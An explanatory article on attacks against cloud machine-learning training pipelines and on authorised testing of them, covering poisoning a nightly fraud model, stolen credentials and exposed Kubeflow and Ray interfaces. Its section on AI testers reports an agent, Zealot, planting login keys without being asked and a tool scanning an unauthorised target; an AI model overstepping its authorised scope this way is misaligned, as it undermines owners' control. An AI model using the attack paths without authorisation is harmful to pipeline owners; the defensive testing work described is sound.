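# Attacks on machine-learning training pipelines in the cloud, and how to test for them

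## How a cloud training pipeline works and what an attacker can change

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts as it works through examples. A training pipeline is the automated chain of jobs that turns raw data into a trained, released model. Many organisations run theirs on computers rented from a cloud provider, because training needs expensive processors for some hours and then leaves them idle. Anyone who can change one of the jobs, or the code, data, permissions or saved files it relies on, may be able to steal computing power, copy the model or alter what it learns. To find these weaknesses before an attacker does, security testers authorised by the owner need to know what runs, on which machine and with whose permissions.

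### From a notebook to a released model

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning as a continuous operation, divides the work into eight steps. A team gathers data, studies it, cleans and splits it, trains a model, tests the model on data kept out of training, confirms that it beats a baseline, deploys it and monitors its performance. In the simplest setup, a data scientist does most of this by hand in a notebook, a web page that runs code a few lines at a time and shows the results underneath, and gives the engineers a new model a couple of times a year. A team that automates the work deploys the pipeline itself, which then produces a new model whenever a trigger fires, such as a scheduled time, the arrival of new data or a drop in the deployed model's accuracy. Nobody has to watch each run, so a change that an intruder makes early in the pipeline can reach the released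 model without anyone seeing it.

The code for a training job sits in a notebook or in a code repository, which stores every version of a team's programs. A person or a trigger sends the job to the orchestrator, the software that starts, schedules and tracks the pipeline's jobs (such as Kubeflow, Ray or Argo Workflows). The orchestrator accepts jobs through a job-submission interface, which is either a web page or a programming interface that other software calls. In Kubeflow, a developer describes the pipeline in Python as a graph of steps, each of which waits for the outputs it needs, and a tool compiles this description into a text file that the orchestrator follows. Someone who can replace that file can change what the pipeline does without changing the training code in the repository.

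Each step runs as a worker, a process that usually lives in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. According to DevOpsCube's *Kubeflow Pipelines Tutorial*, a small helper process runs before each step and checks whether Kubeflow already has a stored result for it. If so, Kubeflow skips the step. Otherwise, the helper collects the inputs and a new worker starts from the container image the pipeline's author specified. Skipping saves money, but it means a step can count as complete on a night when none of its code ran. If someone tampered with the stored result on an earlier day, the tampering also affects tonight's model.

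Every file that the pipeline saves is called an artifact. Artifacts include processed data, the finished model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training so that a run can resume after a crash. The finished model goes into a model registry, the catalogue from which the company releases approved versions. A model in the registry is not necessarily approved. The sample pipeline in Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* trains the model, uploads it to the registry, and only then evaluates it and sends an email, so release has to depend on a later check. Google Cloud recommends comparing the new model with the one in service, both overall and on separate segments of the data, since a good average can hide one region where the model does badly.

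The same guide describes a record of who or what started each run, which code versions and settings it used, where each artifact went, and which earlier model to restore if the new one fails. Engineers keep these records for debugging and rollback. A tester needs the same information to check whether a run was the one the company intended.

### Machines, permissions and identities

Kubeflow and many other orchestrators run on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. Google Cloud's *Get started with Kubernetes* defines the basic terms. A node is one physical or virtual machine, and a cluster is a group of nodes that people use as if it were a single machine. A pod is the smallest unit of work that can be placed on a node, and it contains one or more containers that share its resources. A namespace groups pods within a cluster; for example, each team can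 have its own namespace.

Grouping alone does not restrict access. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main built-in barriers: role-based access control, which limits what each user or program may do in the cluster, and network policies, which limit which pods and namespaces can exchange traffic. An administrator has to write the rules for both. The paper lists unchanged default settings and badly written access rules among the common causes of breaches.

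A service identity is the account a job runs as, and its permissions decide what the job can read and change. Kubernetes has its own kind, called a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace has a default account, which Kubernetes assigns to any pod that doesn't specify another, and the account's credentials are placed inside the pod unless someone turns this off. At first, the default account can do almost nothing except list the functions the cluster offers. But if an administrator binds a role to it, perhaps to get a single failing job to work, every pod that uses the account gains that role's permissions.

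A cloud provider has a separate system of permissions for its own services, such as file storage. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, a customer can attach a role to a rented machine to give the programs on it certain permissions. The example in AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* is permission to use a particular storage bucket (a named container for files). The programs get temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address inside the machine that AWS's *IMDS credential provider* describes as a local endpoint. AWS's *Use credentials for Amazon EC2 instance metadata* explains that the AWS command-line tool requests them automatically. Developers therefore have no reason to write a permanent password into their code, which would be less safe. But an intruder's program on the same machine can often make the same request and then read anything in the company's storage that the training job is allowed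 to read.

### A fraud model that retrains every night

Suppose a company processes card payments and uses a model to estimate the chance that each one is fraudulent. It retrains the model every night because fraudsters change their methods. Stripe, a real payments company, announced nightly training of its fraud models in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, and a Stripe engineer said in the company's *How we built it* that training took less than two hours as of 2023. The imagined company's pipeline has six parts that matter for a test.

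| Part | What it does | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Holds the training code and the list of steps | Whatever runs the next night |
| Outside dataset supplier | Sends a daily file of payments with fraud labels | One of the inputs; the supplier has no account at the company |
| Notebook user | Tries out ideas during the day | May submit jobs to the orchestrator |
| Training worker | Trains the model at night | Reads payment history and the supplier's file; writes to the artifact bucket |
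| Artifact bucket | Stores prepared data, checkpoints and finished models | Whatever later steps load from it |
| Release job | Compares the new model with the current one, registers it and puts it into service | The model that scores tomorrow's payments |

Shortly after midnight, the orchestrator fetches the current code and starts the worker. The worker reads the company's payments and the supplier's file, saves checkpoints during training, and writes the finished model to the bucket. The release job retrieves the model before morning.

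Because the pipeline trains a new model every night, a successful change takes effect within a day. But if every run starts from fresh weights, the next night's model replaces the altered one, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to change something the pipeline will read again, such as the code, the settings or the supplier's file. If the company saves time by starting from the previous checkpoint, altered weights may carry over from night to night without further work by the attacker.

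### What an attacker might want

Some attackers want only the processors. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes attackers who mined cryptocurrency on machine-learning nodes, which tend to be powerful and sometimes have graphics processors. Such attackers use the job-submission interface and the worker. They don't need to access the payment data or influence the fraud model, so a stolen login from the notebook user would be enough if it let them start a job.

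An attacker who wants to steal data or models needs permission to read them, and the best places to look are the artifact bucket, the registry and the worker's own data sources. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins, who tests clients' defences for IBM's X-Force Red team, describes what an attacker can find: the storage contains the trained weights, the registry shows which models perform best, and notebooks can contain passwords for other services. A competitor could use a stolen model to save development costs. Hawkins also notes that a criminal with a private copy of a fraud model can test payments against it and send only those that score as safe. Bouras and colleagues built a small version of this threat using a model that reads handwritten digits. In their version, an insider who can start a pod copies the trained model from shared storage and uses it to calculate misleading inputs.

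To alter the model, an attacker needs write access to something upstream of release, such as the repository, the list of steps, the supplier's file or the bucket. A small alteration to a fraud model can be hard to detect because fraud is rare. Stripe puts it at about one payment in 1,000, so a model that approved every payment would still be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose the unaltered model catches 900 of the roughly 1,000 fraudulent payments in a million, and the altered one misses ten more, all of a kind the attacker plans to use. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.001 of a percentage point. The share of fraud caught falls from 90% to 89%, which a release job might well accept as normal variation from night to night. Only a check on that particular kind of payment would show a large drop.

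The last aim is to reach other systems through the worker's credentials and its place on the network. Hawkins reports that training machines frequently hold credentials for other parts of the business, including its central data stores, in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). The intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) began in a data-processing pipeline and spread to several internal clusters. An attacker with this aim may leave the fraud model untouched, in which case examining the model won't reveal the attack.

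### Workflow manipulation and data poisoning

Workflow manipulation means changing, without permission, which steps a pipeline runs or their order, code or settings. In data poisoning, the pipeline runs as its owner designed it, but on data that an attacker has tampered with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attacker's control of a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It lists control of the source code, including third-party libraries, as a separate capability.

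Data poisoning and workflow manipulation can produce the same fraud model. In data poisoning, the supplier might label a certain kind of stolen-card payment as legitimate, so that the model learns to approve such payments even though every record of the run is accurate. In workflow manipulation, an intruder with a developer's login might add a line to the training code that discards the correct labels for those payments. The supplier's file is then correct, but the model may come out much the same. Switching off the step that compares the new model with the old is also workflow manipulation. An investigator can find the intruder's changes by comparing last night's code and settings with the approved versions, and the false labels by inspecting the supplier's file, but neither check will detect both attacks.

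An attacker who overwrites the finished model in the bucket changes neither the steps nor the data. This falls under what NIST calls model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its weights directly. An attacker can also use data to change the steps. A data file can contain instructions that the worker executes when it opens the file, so a file from the supplier can change the code that runs.

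The distinction also affects who looks for the problem. NIST leaves attacks on the computing platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which makes sense for a catalogue but is awkward for a pipeline's owner. A cloud security team may find that too many people can edit the training job without considering how an edit could change what the model learns. A machine-learning team may test the data and the model thoroughly but never check who can edit the job. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting gap, in which neither dataset audits nor inspections of the released model cover the training run itself.

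### Why training systems attract attackers

A training system exists to run code that people send it, whereas in most web services, a stranger's ability to run code of their choice is a serious flaw. The security documentation for Ray says that the software "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code tunes a model or installs a rootkit (software that hides an intruder). Kinetic's *Security and Threat Model*, which covers a smaller tool for running Python functions on a cluster, says that arbitrary code execution is the tool's purpose and that everyone who can submit a job counts as trusted. Both projects rely on outside protection, such as network rules and narrow permissions. This design is defensible, but it fails badly if the people who install the software assume that it protects itself. A useful test report identifies who can submit code to such a system and what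 that code can reach, since reporting only that it runs arbitrary code adds little.

The fraud worker can usually reach a lot. Training begins with combining data from several sources, so the worker needs to read payment records that the company may hide from most employees. The processors are also valuable to an attacker. Because they are expensive, teams have a reason to share one cluster, but sharing is less safe because Ray does not enforce isolation between jobs on the same cluster. Its documentation recommends separate clusters for jobs that need isolation.

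Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecMLOps* that current approaches treat security as an afterthought. They are proposing their own framework, and they base this claim on a review of earlier literature, not a survey of working pipelines. The claim is plausible because the data scientists who build models might not be experienced software engineers, as Google Cloud notes, yet their accounts can start jobs and read the data. Hawkins recommends guarding these accounts as closely as a database administrator's. He says that he and his colleagues have carried out the attacks he describes during engagements for clients, which is good evidence that real companies have these weaknesses, though he doesn't say how many clients' defences held.

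## Planning a test: starting positions, attack paths and safe limits

Testing a training pipeline involves many of the same actions as attacking one, so the owner and testers agree beforehand on what the testers may touch, where they start and when they must stop. The starting position largely determines what a test can find. Testers who start with a data scientist's login will learn a lot about notebooks and storage permissions, but may never look at the file that an outside supplier sends every day.

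### Permission and the cloud provider's rules

The pipeline's owner gives the testers written permission, which names the accounts, clusters, buckets and repositories they may use, sets the dates, and lists the systems they must leave alone. For the payments company that retrains its fraud model every night, the excluded systems would probably include the live payment service and any database of real card numbers. The company can't give permission to test its dataset supplier's computers. Testers who want to know what a harmful supplier file would do can write one and put it where the supplier's file normally arrives.

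Cloud providers set rules for testing because many customers share their infrastructure. AWS, Microsoft and Google let customers run penetration tests without asking first. In these tests, testers look for weaknesses in agreed systems and try to exploit them. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires that the test affect only the customer's own projects. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure in 2017, but outside testers still need explicit written authorisation from whoever owns the resources. For a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate a real attacker, AWS customers have to submit a request describing the plan and its risks. Some services have stricter rules, so a planner has to check every service the pipeline uses. AWS, for example, permits no customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, its contact-centre service.

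Two rules in Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* complicate tests of training pipelines. Testers may attack their client's accounts, but they may not use anyone else's credentials, including ones that have leaked publicly. A client can avoid disputes over ownership by issuing a credential for the test. The second rule prohibits extracting training data, model weights and training code. Microsoft presumably means its own models, but the rule doesn't say so, and a team that plans to copy a client's model out of Azure should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that this is allowed.

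Testers will often find more credentials during a test, some for systems outside the agreed scope. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies of AI testers, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. Before an AI agent tries any credential it finds, they want a record of where the credential came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on, when it expires and how the agent may check it. Human testers would benefit from keeping the same record.

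Both sides need a way to halt the test immediately. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), people and AI agents tested a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end the session, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network for trouble. A company testing its pipeline could use the same arrangement, with named contacts and a list of events that stop work, such as signs of a real intruder or the appearance of customer data. The list should also include finding a flaw in the provider's own service, because Microsoft requires testers to stop and report it. Microsoft also keeps its automatic defences on and may interrupt a valid test, so the testers should have their authorisation ready to send.

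The nightly run adds a deadline for cleanup, since it may pick up anything the testers leave in the repository or the bucket. The simplest precaution is to suspend the release job until the testers have cleaned up, and keep the previous model in service meanwhile.

### Harmless markers and a copy of the pipeline

A marker is a harmless change that proves a tester could have made a harmful one. To show that they can write to the artifact bucket, testers upload a small text file with a unique name and leave the real model alone. To show that they can run code in the worker, they make it write an agreed line to its log. For the supplier's data, they can add a few invented payments to a merchant that doesn't exist and check whether these reach the training set. Microsoft encourages customers to test their monitoring in a similar way with EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs are designed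 to treat as malware.

However, a manager who reads about a stray text file may think the problem is minor. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes giving each finding two severity scores. The potential score is the full severity of the weakness on a standard scale. The demonstrated score is the lower of that severity and a cap that depends on what the testers did. If a weakness rates 9 out of 10 and the cap for writing a file is 7, the report would give 7 as demonstrated and 9 as potential, so the testers' restraint wouldn't make the risk look smaller.

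Testers can't learn everything from markers. To find out whether the release job would accept a model that nobody at the company trained, they have to submit one to it. Hawkins advises running this kind of test outside production. The company can build a copy of the pipeline with the same permissions, network rules, software versions and default accounts, but with invented payments and a release job that puts models into a service no customer uses. The copy can use a small training sample and cheap processors, unless the testers also want to measure how an attack changes the model's accuracy.

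If the worker in a copied pipeline still holds production credentials, testers may reach real payment records from an environment they believed was safe. If an engineer removed unneeded permissions while building the copy, attacks that would succeed in production will fail there. Testers should therefore compare the settings of the two pipelines before they start and list the differences in their report.

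The reviewers in Markovic's article also want AI testing systems to restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy they change, and want evaluators to measure how well the systems do this. In a training pipeline, deleting the marker may not be enough, because a stored step result or an old checkpoint can bring it back. A reasonable final check is to rerun the whole pipeline and search the outputs for the marker.

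### Four ways to test

| Method | Cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration review | Lowest, since software can do much of the work | Single errors, such as a bucket that every employee can write to | Combinations of settings that are harmless separately |
| Attack-path analysis | Moderate; someone has to collect the permissions and check the results | Chains of permissions that lead from a starting position to a target | Links that don't appear in the permissions, such as a flaw in a library |
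| Assumed-breach test | Higher; skilled people work for days or weeks, often on a copy | Routes that work in practice from the chosen foothold | How an attacker would gain the foothold, and routes from other footholds |
| Full adversary simulation | Highest; a team may need months | Whether an outsider can get in, and whether the staff notice | Most routes other than the one the team follows |

In a configuration review, someone compares the pipeline's settings with a list of safe ones. It's worth doing first so that skilled testers aren't paid to find simple mistakes, such as a public bucket. But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an attacker can combine minor flaws into a usable path. For example, it may be reasonable to let a notebook user write to the artifact bucket, and to let the release job load whatever is there. Together, these settings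 let the notebook user choose the model that scores payments.

Attack-path analysis looks for such combinations. An analyst or a program collects the permissions and connections into a graph, then searches it for routes to whatever the company wants to protect. Nobody has to touch the running system. The result is a list of possible routes, some of which may not work because of a network rule or a software version that the graph leaves out.

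An assumed-breach test shows which of these routes work. The company gives the testers one foothold, such as a data scientist's credential, and they try to reach the target from there. In a full adversary simulation, the team starts outside the company and has to get in without being noticed. This is the most realistic test of the staff and their monitoring, but it's a poor way to examine a training pipeline because the team may spend most of its time on phishing emails and then reach the model by a single route. Most companies would probably learn more about their pipelines by spending the same money on several short assumed-breach tests.

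### Choosing the foothold

Hawkins's seven scenarios from client engagements are a useful pattern for an assumed-breach test. All depend on valid credentials. In one, the intruder finds an access token for the code repository on a shared drive. In others, the intruder takes a password from a data scientist's workstation, tricks a data scientist into approving a login, or finds AWS keys in a public code repository. A client can instead give the testers the credential at the start, which leaves them more time to test the pipeline.

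For his scenarios on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, Hawkins also gives the minimum permissions the attacker needs. S3 is AWS's file storage.

| Attacker's aim | Access to SageMaker | Access to S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on a notebook's machine | Administrative | None listed |
| Copy a model | Read only | Read only |
| Replace a model's files | Read only | Read and write |

An attacker can therefore replace a model without permission to change anything in SageMaker itself. A company that limits who administers its machine-learning service, but lets many people write to storage, has left its models exposed. The minimum permissions also help in designing the test. The company should give the testers a credential that matches a real job, and count how many employees and service identities have at least the same access. Testers with an administrator's credential will find attacks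 that no ordinary data scientist could carry out, and if they have fewer permissions than real data scientists, a failed attack proves little.

None of the seven scenarios starts with a harmful data file, so a test that copied only Hawkins's footholds would leave out the fraud company's supplier, which sends data but has no account. The company needs at least three starting positions: a code contributor's repository access, the notebook user's login, and the ability to place a file where the supplier's data arrives.

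### Four paths to the live fraud model

A tester can draw these starting positions as a graph in which an arrow from one part to another means that whoever controls the first can change the second. The code contributor, the supplier and the notebook user each have an arrow to the worker. The worker has an arrow to the artifact bucket, and so does the notebook user, who can write there directly. The bucket has an arrow to the release job, which loads whatever is in the bucket, and the release job has an arrow to production.

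The number of paths to any part is the sum of the paths to the parts that point to it. Three paths reach the worker. Those three and the notebook user's direct path reach the bucket, and all four continue through the release job to production.

Suppose the worker now digitally signs each finished model with a secret key, and the release job rejects any model whose signature doesn't match. A matching signature shows that the worker produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

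| Path to production | Does the signature stop it? | Where to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributor → worker → bucket → release job | No | Review code changes before the worker runs them |
| Dataset supplier → worker → bucket → release job | No | Check the file before the worker opens it or learns from it |
| Notebook user → worker → bucket → release job | No | Restrict which jobs the user can submit and which service identity they run as |
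| Notebook user → bucket → release job | Yes | Check the signature at release, or remove the user's write permission |

On the first three paths, the worker itself produces the altered model, so it signs that model like any other. Signing is still worthwhile, but it blocks only the fourth path, and only if the release job also checks that the model comes from last night's run. Otherwise, the notebook user could put back an old model with a valid signature.

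All four paths go through the release job, so comparing the new model with the old one there covers them all, but a small change aimed at one kind of payment can pass that comparison. The company can't close the route from the worker to the bucket, because legitimate models use it too. The remaining places for controls are the points where the contributor, the supplier and the notebook user enter.

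Testers can also use the graph to check that the signature works. Before the company adds the signature, they send one harmless marker along each path in the copy, and all four should reach the released model. Afterward, three should arrive and the release job should reject the one written directly to the bucket. If all four still arrive, the release job isn't enforcing the check. If none do, it may be rejecting everything, so the testers also need an ordinary run in which a legitimate model gets through. There are four paths only if the code contributor can't edit the release job. If the release code is in the same repository, the contributor could switch off the signature check, which adds a fifth path.

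### Using threat catalogues to look for gaps

A team that draws its own graph can leave out attacks it hasn't thought of, so it helps to consult public catalogues of attackers' methods. MITRE, an American not-for-profit, maintains ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's threat matrix for Kubernetes uses the same layout for clusters. All three group techniques by purpose, such as gaining a first foothold or stealing credentials. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes how defenders use ATT&CK to see where their controls are strong and where they may have gaps.

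Testers need more than one catalogue of attack techniques to plan a pipeline test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps specific to AI and ATT&CK for the steps around them, such as misusing credentials. If an intruder steals a notebook user's login, starts a container in the cluster and tampers with the training data, the tester can look up the theft in ATT&CK, the container launch in the Kubernetes matrix and the tampering in ATLAS.

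ATT&CK includes little about attacks on training. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) describes a campaign against exposed servers running Ray and lists ten techniques, including theft of password hashes and cryptocurrency mining. All ten come from the general catalogue for company networks, and none involves changing a training job or a model. The list may describe the campaign accurately, but a tester who used it as a checklist would not check whether an intruder could alter the fraud model. The Kubernetes matrix is similarly limited, because it's useful for exposed interfaces and stolen service-account credentials but covers a training worker only as it would any other container.

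*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATLAS the most comprehensive of the catalogues it reviews for threats to models and their supply chains. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't prescribe controls. The database held only 26 documented attacks when *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) drew on it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) finds an entry for poisoned training data but none for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a finished model further to make it misbehave. ATLAS may well be the best catalogue available and still have large gaps. MITRE keeps adding to it, so a tester should check the current version.

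A tester who reads the catalogue entry "Poison Training Data" still has to realise that a stored step result, a replaced checkpoint or a disabled comparison could have much the same effect on the fraud model. One entry can also apply to several attack paths, so a team could test the supplier's file, mark poisoning as tested and never try the notebook user's access to the same data. It's safer to count tested paths first, then use the catalogues to look for missing ones.

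### AI models as testers

AI can find links that a company's own graph doesn't contain. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42 used a language model to examine the code of the Python library for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. The researchers repeatedly narrowed the language model's focus and told it which patterns to look for. They found that when a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the library chose a predictable name and checked whether the bucket existed, but not who owned it. A stranger could have created the bucket first and replaced the customer's model. Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google completed its fix on April 15.

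If the fraud company had used the affected versions with their default settings, a stranger with no account there might have had another path to its model. A graph of the company's permissions wouldn't have included this path, because the flaw was in someone else's code. Human testers with two weeks to examine a pipeline would probably not read the libraries it depends on. Hadad says analysis that once took days is now much faster, but gives no figure for the hours saved or the number of false leads.

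Unit 42 also built Zealot, a team of AI agents that attacks cloud systems. The researchers gave it a deliberately insecure Google Cloud environment and one instruction, to steal sensitive data from a database. Zealot found a vulnerable web application, used it to obtain a service identity's credentials from the metadata service, and gave itself the storage permission it needed to take the data. People had to intervene when an agent kept examining an irrelevant address. Without being asked, Zealot also planted login keys on a machine so that it could return. Unit 42 concludes that breaking any one link in the attack chain stalls the operation. That is true when there is only one chain, but at the fraud company, an agent that lost the direct-write path would have three others to try.

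Results from one environment may not carry over to another. The review in Markovic's article found that AI agents handle separate stages of an attack well but often lose track of credentials and routes between stages. In a benchmark it cites, at most 31% of complete attacks succeeded. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments, while the best alternative did so in 3. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the live university network, it stalled early and found nothing.

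Lin and colleagues' system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were valid, compared with 6 of 11 when it used a different set of models. Most of the professionals reported no invalid ones. These models are now more than a year old, so current ones probably do better. Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13, and most were each found by only one or two people. A single tester's clean report is therefore weak evidence that a large system is safe, and a second tester who works differently can add a lot.

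AI makes a second opinion cheaper, with some versions of ARTEMIS costing $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional, but someone has to check the results. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports a survey by the testing company Pentest-Tools in which nine in ten of those who had used AI to generate findings said that some needed significant manual validation. One respondent spent two days sorting through 300 findings and discarded 250. At $60 an hour, two eight-hour days cost $960, enough to run the cheaper ARTEMIS for 53 hours. The reviewers in Markovic's article also advise against using the same model to carry out an action and check whether it worked. The fraud company could simply check whether the marker appears in the release log.

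A company could also run an AI tester several times, since one run may miss what another finds. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) measures this variation by running each model 100 times against the same target with the same instructions. After repeated runs, the company can report in how many the tester completed each attack path, which is more informative than a single success or failure.

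IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* reports on a survey from September 2026 in which 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack unsupervised. Dos Santos argues that software around the model should enforce the limits of a test, since an agent may ignore or misread a written instruction. He tried this with NeuroSploit, a tool he built, and it correctly removed an unauthorised machine from the list of places the agent could go. But when the main target was itself unauthorised, the tool scanned it anyway and recorded the start of the test as allowed. The fraud company would be safer running an agent only in the copy of its pipeline, under a service identity with no permissions in production, so that the cloud provider's access controls still apply if the tool's own check fails.

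## Who can submit a job: exposed dashboards and interfaces

One path to the live fraud model starts when the notebook user submits a job. The company can restrict that path only if the orchestrator checks who is submitting the job. If the job-submission interface accepts jobs from anyone who connects, a stranger on the internet or a program in another team's pod can take the same path without stealing a password.

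### Why a connection is enough

A job is a request to run a program. In Ray, which spreads Python programs across many machines, whoever submits a job supplies the command that starts it. In Kubeflow, the submitter chooses a container image for each pipeline step. An attacker who can reach either system's interface without logging in can use an ordinary request to run their own code with the job's permissions, without needing to find a bug.

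Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed a bug that let a malformed web address run code through Ray's dashboard. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale pointed out that the bug had given attackers no new abilities, since anyone who could send the address could also submit the same code as a job.

A notebook can also let someone submit jobs. Kubeflow runs each notebook server in a container with its own service account, and Microsoft notes that by default this account can start more containers in its namespace. A tester who checks only the orchestrator's address will miss this route.

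### The Kubeflow mining campaigns

In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters. The image ran XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Most of the clusters also ran Kubeflow, so Microsoft inferred that the attackers had come in through it. Another clue was a namespace called "anonymous", the default name Kubeflow offers on a first visit to the dashboard.

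The dashboard sits behind a gateway that, by default, accepts connections only from inside the cluster. Users elsewhere have to tunnel through the Kubernetes API server. Microsoft believes that some users found this inconvenient and changed a setting to give the gateway a public address. On these clusters, the tunnel had been the only step that authenticated users, so anyone who found the address could create a notebook server from an image of their choice, or open a notebook and start containers from there.

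The second campaign began in late May 2021. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes a sudden rise in pods running TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, on many clusters at once. Weizman, a Microsoft researcher, concluded from the timing that the attackers had scanned for exposed dashboards beforehand and kept a list. On each cluster, the attackers used the dashboard to create a pipeline. One step collected information about the processors, and at least two others mined cryptocurrency, one on ordinary processors and one on graphics processors.

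This time the attackers used the official TensorFlow images from Docker Hub, a public library of container images, and changed only the command that each container ran when it started. Administrators expect to see TensorFlow on a machine-learning cluster, and its graphics-processor version already contained the software that fast mining needs. After the first campaign, Microsoft had advised companies to allow only trusted images. That rule would have stopped the 2020 image, but a company that trusted TensorFlow would still have let the 2021 attackers through. Weizman therefore recommends inspecting the start command of every TensorFlow container. A tester's marker job should likewise use an image the company already approves. Otherwise, the cluster may reject the job because of its image, and the tester won't learn whether a stranger can submit one.

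### ShadowRay

Ray's interface became controversial in November 2023, when researchers published five CVEs (numbered entries in a public list of software flaws). Anyscale had fixed four by the end of the month. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned the lack of a login. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, it lets a remote attacker run any code through the job-submission interface of Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Researchers rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet.

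Attackers were already using it. According to MITRE, the first campaign, ShadowRay, ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and targeted organizations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months. Many machines also held a history of earlier commands, which could reveal what was on them and leak production passwords. Oligo published its findings on March 26, 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the "ShadowRay" Campaign*.

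Oligo called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure, and MITRE repeats the description. Whether that description is accurate depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The Kubeflow attackers had mined cryptocurrency on machine-learning clusters almost four years earlier, but they got in through dashboards that Microsoft called misconfigured, and Anyscale would describe the Ray servers in much the same way.

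### ShadowRay 2.0

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that in early November 2025 Oligo found a different group exploiting the same weakness. The attackers sent many Ray servers a small job that made each server contact an address the attackers were watching, to find out which ones would run a stranger's code. They then submitted larger jobs. When these failed, they read the error messages in Ray's job logs and sent corrected versions. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the programs, because the code contained the kind of explanatory comments that such models produce.

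To spread through a cluster, the attackers got a list of its working nodes from Ray and submitted a job for each one. Ray lets developers assign work to a particular machine, so the attackers didn't need another flaw or a password for the other nodes. Anyone who could submit one job effectively controlled every machine in the cluster. The attackers also used captured clusters to look for exposed Ray servers elsewhere.

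The attackers' program counted the processors in a cluster and asked Ray for about 60% of them. This left enough capacity for the owner's work to continue and made the theft harder to notice. Mining fully occupied about 60% of one cluster of more than a thousand nodes, and an alarm that watched only the cluster's average use might not have gone off. The attackers also hid their use of graphics processors from Ray. On one machine, mining software occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% use. An owner who suspects mining should therefore measure processor use with something other than Ray.

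The researchers found that, besides using victims' computing time, the attackers had taken credentials with full control of a production application's database. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report that anyone altered a model, though an attacker with this access could have replaced a checkpoint if the job had permission to write checkpoints.

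Taking the attackers' files offline hardly slowed them. GitLab, a code-hosting service, closed their account on November 5, and by November 10 they were operating from GitHub. GitHub closed that account on November 17, and they opened another within two hours. Closing the interface would have kept the attackers out of a company's systems, whereas blocking one of these addresses would have delayed them by a few days at most.

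### How many servers the attackers reached

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Only some were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and the researchers don't say how many. The count also includes honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers.

The growth is also hard to measure. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that they saw only a few thousand exposed servers during the first campaign, but a caption to their chart describes a tenfold increase to more than 200,000, which would imply about 20,000 at the start. Some of the increase may be honeypots that researchers added after ShadowRay made Ray a well-known target.

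The figures for the first campaign have a similar problem. eSecurity Planet reported in 2024 that Oligo had detected hundreds of compromised servers. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number compromised at thousands, the same figure they gave for all servers exposed at the time. The evidence for break-ins is strong, since the researchers watched attackers' jobs running in victims' dashboards, but nobody has published a reliable total for either campaign.

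### Whether a missing login is a vulnerability

Anyscale argued in 2023 that Ray's missing login was not a bug, because the owner is responsible for keeping untrusted machines away from Ray. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication as an extra layer of security.

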